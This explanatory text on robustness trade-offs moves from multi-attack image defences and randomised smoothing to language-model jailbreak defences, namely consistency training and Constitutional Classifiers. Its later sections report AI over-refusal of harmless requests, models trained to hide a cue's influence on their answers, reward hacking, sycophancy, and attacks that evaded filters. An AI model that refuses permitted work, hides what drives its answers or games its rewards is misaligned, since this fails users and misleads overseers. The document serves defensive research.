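In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the penalty reduced forgetting considerably. Fine-tuning an $\ell_2$-trained network on StAdv alone lowered its accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks from 69.70% to 45.45%. With the penalty in both stages, accuracy fell from 69.84% to 62.22%. The next round of fine-tuning, on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, lowered accuracy under StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2% without the penalty and from 61.5% to 47.3% with it.

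Continuing to train on old attacks helped even more than the penalty did. After a final round of training on Recolor alone, union accuracy was 2.5% without the penalty and 19.2% with it. When the defender instead picked an attack for each batch from all those known so far, picking the hardest ones more often, union accuracy was 29.4% without the penalty and 34.9% with it.

This penalised sequence had 87.62% clean accuracy and 34.92% union accuracy after 27 hours of training. Maximum training from scratch had 84.3% clean accuracy and 37.44% union accuracy after 61 hours. The sequence's clean accuracy was about 3.3 points higher and its union accuracy about 2.5 points lower, with less than half the training time.

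The time saving came from fine-tuning rather than the penalty, because a sequence with no penalty that used the maximum loss in each round also took 27 hours. This sequence reached 83.6% clean accuracy and 36.0% union accuracy. Starting it with $\ell_\infty$ attacks instead of $\ell_2$ ones raised its union accuracy to 41.5%, above both maximum training from scratch and the penalised sequence in the same order (38.2%). The choice of the first attack can therefore matter more than the penalty.

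On the other data sets, training from scratch did better. On ImageNette, maximum training had a union accuracy of 55.3%, compared with 42.6% for the penalised sequence. However, the sequence took about 4 hours instead of 15, and its clean accuracy was two points higher. On CIFAR-100, the penalty generally did not improve on plain fine-tuning.

The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was also the least rigorously tested. Adding the penalty to $\ell_2$ training, before any fine-tuning, raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2%. As with logit pairing, shrinking the logits lowers this penalty, and that may only make mistakes harder for the attack to find. Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack for the norm-bounded attacks but only a 20-step attack for StAdv, so a stronger version might find more mistakes.

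### A guarantee for one norm

Randomised smoothing is narrower than these defences, but it comes with a proof. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds bell-shaped random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network chooses this class with probability $p > 0.5$, no $\ell_2$ change smaller than

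$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.98$, the guaranteed budget is about 0.51. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a probability of 0.85 is enough for the same budget, but heavier noise makes pictures harder to classify, which tends to lower clean accuracy.

The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, so gradient masking cannot inflate it. But it covers other kinds of change only if their $\ell_2$ length is small enough. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ guarantee of 0.5 falls well short of covering the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The defender must also run the network on many noisy copies of each input to estimate $p$, which means that much of the computation happens when the classifier is in use.

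### Choosing a defence

The next table compares the options that Dai and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with the same network. The known attack is $\ell_2$, and union accuracy covers all four attacks. Both sequences start with $\ell_2$ attacks.

| Training | Clean | Known attack | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ attacks only | 91.2% | 69.7% | 1.2% | 9 |
| $\ell_2$ attacks only, with logit penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | 31.3% | 17 |
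| All four, random | 86.3% | 65.9% | 30.8% | 13 |
| All four, average | 87.8% | 68.6% | 30.4% | 52 |
| All four, maximum | 84.3% | 57.6% | 37.4% | 61 |
| Sequence, maximum loss, no penalty | 83.6% | 66.2% | 36.0% | 27 |
| Sequence, sampled attacks, with logit penalty | 87.6% | 68.1% | 34.9% | 27 |

The times are approximate, and elsewhere in the same work Dai and colleagues give 56 hours for maximum training and 11 hours for $\ell_2$ training with the penalty.

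Plain $\ell_2$ training is reasonable when something outside the classifier limits the attacker to the known $\ell_2$ attack. It gives the highest clean accuracy, and none of the broader defences is meaningfully better against that attack. If the defender knows the kind of attack but not its strength, training across a range of budgets suits the problem better than adding unrelated attacks.

If other attacks are possible but the defender cannot specify them, the logit penalty is a good first addition. It lowers clean accuracy by less than two points and matches the union accuracy of average training on all four attacks, provided that its result against StAdv holds up. But the protection shrinks as the list of attacks grows. In another test by Dai and colleagues, with 12 attacks and a weaker penalty, the union accuracy of an $\ell_2$-trained network rose only from 0.1% to 5.9%.

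Random training suits a defender who knows all the attacks but has little computing time. Average training takes four times as long for about 1.5 points more clean accuracy and no gain in union accuracy.

Maximum training suits defenders who expect frequent attacks from someone who can find the network's weakest point. It makes fewer errors overall than the penalised sequence only if such an attacker alters more than 57% of images, according to the break-even formula of Samsinger and colleagues. The threshold falls to about 14% on ImageNette, where maximum training has a much larger lead in union accuracy.

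Training on attacks in sequence makes most sense when a new attack appears against a classifier already in use, since each update on CIFAR-10 took about three hours with the penalty. The defender should keep training on the old attacks, and can retrain from scratch later if that works better on the data set. Merged copies are worth trying when the expected attacks are norm-bounded and clean accuracy matters enough to justify about twice the training. Randomised smoothing is better when a proven guarantee against $\ell_2$ changes up to a certain size matters more than protection against other attacks, and when the classifier has time to process many copies of each input.

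## Does the same trade-off appear in language models and their safety filters?

In language models, the known perturbation is a known type of jailbreak, a prompt that rewords or wraps a harmful request so that the model answers it. The model either answers or refuses, so robust accuracy corresponds to the share of jailbreaks that fail. The loss in clean accuracy corresponds to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

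No norm measures how far a wrapped request is from the plain one, so the defender cannot set a perturbation budget. The threat model is usually a collection of known wrappers instead, and training on them does not guarantee protection against others.

### Matching plain and wrapped requests

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a wrapped prompt as it responds to the plain one. Its forerunners are logit pairing and TRADES, which penalise differences between a model's outputs on a clean image and on its attacked copy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares two versions of the method.

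Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, works on outputs. Before training, the model answers each plain prompt $x$. Training then makes the same answer $y$ more likely when the model sees the wrapped prompt $x'$:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x')$$

For a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal. Strictly, this is data augmentation rather than a penalty, because it adds new examples but keeps the usual loss for training on text.

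Activation consistency training, or ACT, does use a penalty. It compares the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{l,t}\left\lVert h_{\theta,l,t}(x') - h_{\theta_0,l,t}(x)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $l$ is a layer, $t$ is a token (a word or part of one), and $\theta_0$ are the weights before training. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable. The formula resembles logit pairing, but in ACT the target comes from a frozen copy of the model, so training cannot reduce the difference by shrinking both sides of the comparison.

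### Protection and over-refusal

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in several ways and kept the pairs where the model refused the plain version but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. Without this filter, training could teach a model to answer harmful requests consistently.

The tests used about 3,100 jailbreaks, in styles both seen and unseen in training, and 191 harmless requests that look harmful. The table averages results over two test sets of each kind. DPO, a common alternative, also trains the model away from its original answer to the wrapped prompt.

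| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| | ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| | BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| | DPO | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| | ACT | 47.5% | 97.1% |
| | BCT | 14.7% | 91.2% |
| | DPO | 9.9% | 81.1% |

BCT stopped most jailbreaks on both models, but it increased over-refusal much more on Gemini than on Gemma. If both kinds of error are equally bad, then by the break-even formula of Samsinger and colleagues, BCT is worthwhile only when jailbreaks make up more than 26% of such requests on Gemini, or more than 7% on Gemma. ACT stopped fewer jailbreaks but caused little or no extra over-refusal.

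The harmless requests were chosen to be difficult, so over-refusal in everyday use would be lower. The test sets are also small. On one of them, Gemini refused ten more of the 86 requests after BCT. Irpan and colleagues picked the training settings with the best harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness, but some milder settings caused less over-refusal. They also left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix into safety training, and they expect that including them would reduce over-refusal.

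The same methods caused almost no loss of clean accuracy when used against sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. With BCT, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer on 79.5% of questions, up from 67.8%, and its accuracy on the unmodified questions rose from 81.4% to 82.3%. On Gemini, accuracy fell by about one point. One likely reason for the difference is that a model doesn't need the user's wrong guess to answer the question. But wording typical of jailbreaks also appears in harmless requests, so a model that learns to refuse it will refuse some of those too.

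### Training on the model's current answers

BCT fixes its target answers before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model answer the wrapped prompt throughout training. A frozen copy sees the plain prompt and scores each token $y_t$ of that answer. The penalty is

$$\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x') - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

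where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.06, the penalty is 2.3. Averaged over the model's own answers, this is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in TRADES but in the opposite direction. The answers are always new, but the jailbreaks come from a fixed collection, so this is still not adversarial training against the current model.

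On three models, 100 jailbreaks for harmful requests not used in training succeeded between 32% and 38% of the time without a defence, and at most 4% of the time after either BCT or the new method. Han and colleagues then trained an automated attacker against each model. It succeeded 97% of the time on average against the undefended models. Against two Qwen models, it succeeded 12% and 4% of the time after BCT, compared with 0% and 1% after the new method. The size of BCT's disadvantage is uncertain, because the paper gives the attacker's average success rate after BCT as 5% in the results, 13% in the abstract and 87% in the introduction.

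On the third model, gpt-oss-20b, the two methods produced about the same robustness. But BCT reduced the model's accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, and made it refuse far more harmless requests. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability, although training the three models with it took about 16 hours, compared with about 20 minutes with BCT.

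### Influence that training hides

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to ignore one kind of misleading cue in multiple-choice questions, then tested them on five other kinds. Training with BCT reduced the average influence of the unseen cues on Llama 3.1 8B, but not on gpt-oss-20b, where one unseen cue became more influential.

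BCT also made both models less likely to mention a cue when it still changed their answer. The target answers come from prompts without a cue, so training discourages any mention of one. As with gradient masking, the failure remains but is harder to detect.

Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the final choice. Suppose a model picks the suggested answer in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it. If $T$ is 1 for a response that picks the suggested answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

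$$-(0.40 - 0.05)(T - 0.40)$$

A response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.21, and one that resists it gets 0.14. The reward disappears once the two rates match, and the model can mention the cue freely. On unseen cues, rate matching worked at least as well as BCT and did not make the models hide the cue's influence. On the cue used in training, it was less effective than BCT, and gpt-oss-20b mentioned that cue less often afterwards.

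Consistency training can also strengthen bad behaviour a model already has. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* (2026) tested seven methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but they increased sycophancy.

### Filters trained on known attack styles

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and add classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such filters at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described them in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples of both, and added versions of these examples in known jailbreak styles.

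This is also data augmentation. The altered examples enter the ordinary classification loss, and their share of the training data plays a role similar to the penalty weight $\lambda$. The output classifier's loss has a regularisation term, but that term trains the classifier to predict text and does not measure harm under an attack.

In more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing the first prototype, none of 113 submitted attacks got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of real user traffic. A later version, which used more kinds of harmless example, more augmentation and new thresholds, refused 1.74% under rules for the same subject. It also blocked more of the attacks recorded during testing, although nobody had designed those attacks against it. Most of the prototype's refusals were therefore unnecessary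 for this level of protection.

Another version, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. The refusal rate rose more for questions about chemistry. This version blocked 95% of attacks in styles left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

Filters can therefore transfer well to new styles of attack, but testers later found two classes of attack that evaded this generation of filters. Evading the filters also left the attacker with a less accurate model. In two examples, accuracy on science questions fell from 74% to 49% and 32%.

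### Better protection at lower cost

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded by judging each answer together with the request that led to it. This made screening take more computation, so they next checked every exchange with a classifier that needs little computation and sent only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. In the final system, the first check is a linear classifier applied to the language model's activations, which adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

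| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with linear classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system is better than the first on all three measures, so in this case stronger protection did not require more refusals. It refused one query in 2,000, and some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals is even lower.

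The failure rates are less certain, because they are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about 19 successful attacks in the queries they sent to the three newer systems, but they found eight. This suggests that the newer systems improved on the first, but the counts are too small to rank them against each other. The test questions and rewards also changed between tests. Expert testers outside the main programme found attacks that worked across the forbidden questions on the two-stage system without the linear classifier, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

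### A deliberate safety margin

Developers can also choose to give up more accuracy on harmless requests, much as the spam filter's owner does by lowering its threshold. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters set to catch many requests that were probably harmless and send them to a less capable model. Anthropic said the filters acted in less than 5% of sessions on average. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that they blocked almost all biology questions, and that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch at first.

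Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies the margin by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that building a more precise filter first would have caused weeks or months of delay. In August, the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. This means the classifier interferes less with harmless requests, but it is unclear whether protection stayed the same, because Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and gives no rate.

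The filters for Fable 5.1, released in September, block 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests. Part of that improvement comes from looser rules, since Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users may now search for software vulnerabilities.

### Over-refusal across models

Over-refusal benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench use safe prompts that look risky. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that these benchmarks mostly evaluate each prompt separately, so they can miss a model that answers a harmless question but refuses a paraphrase of it.

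*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on OR-Bench. The share of harmless prompts they refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and was almost uncorrelated with how often they complied with harmful ones ($r = -0.03$). A high refusal rate on harmless prompts is therefore no sign that a model is safe. But these models differ in much more than strictness, so the comparison does not show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter.
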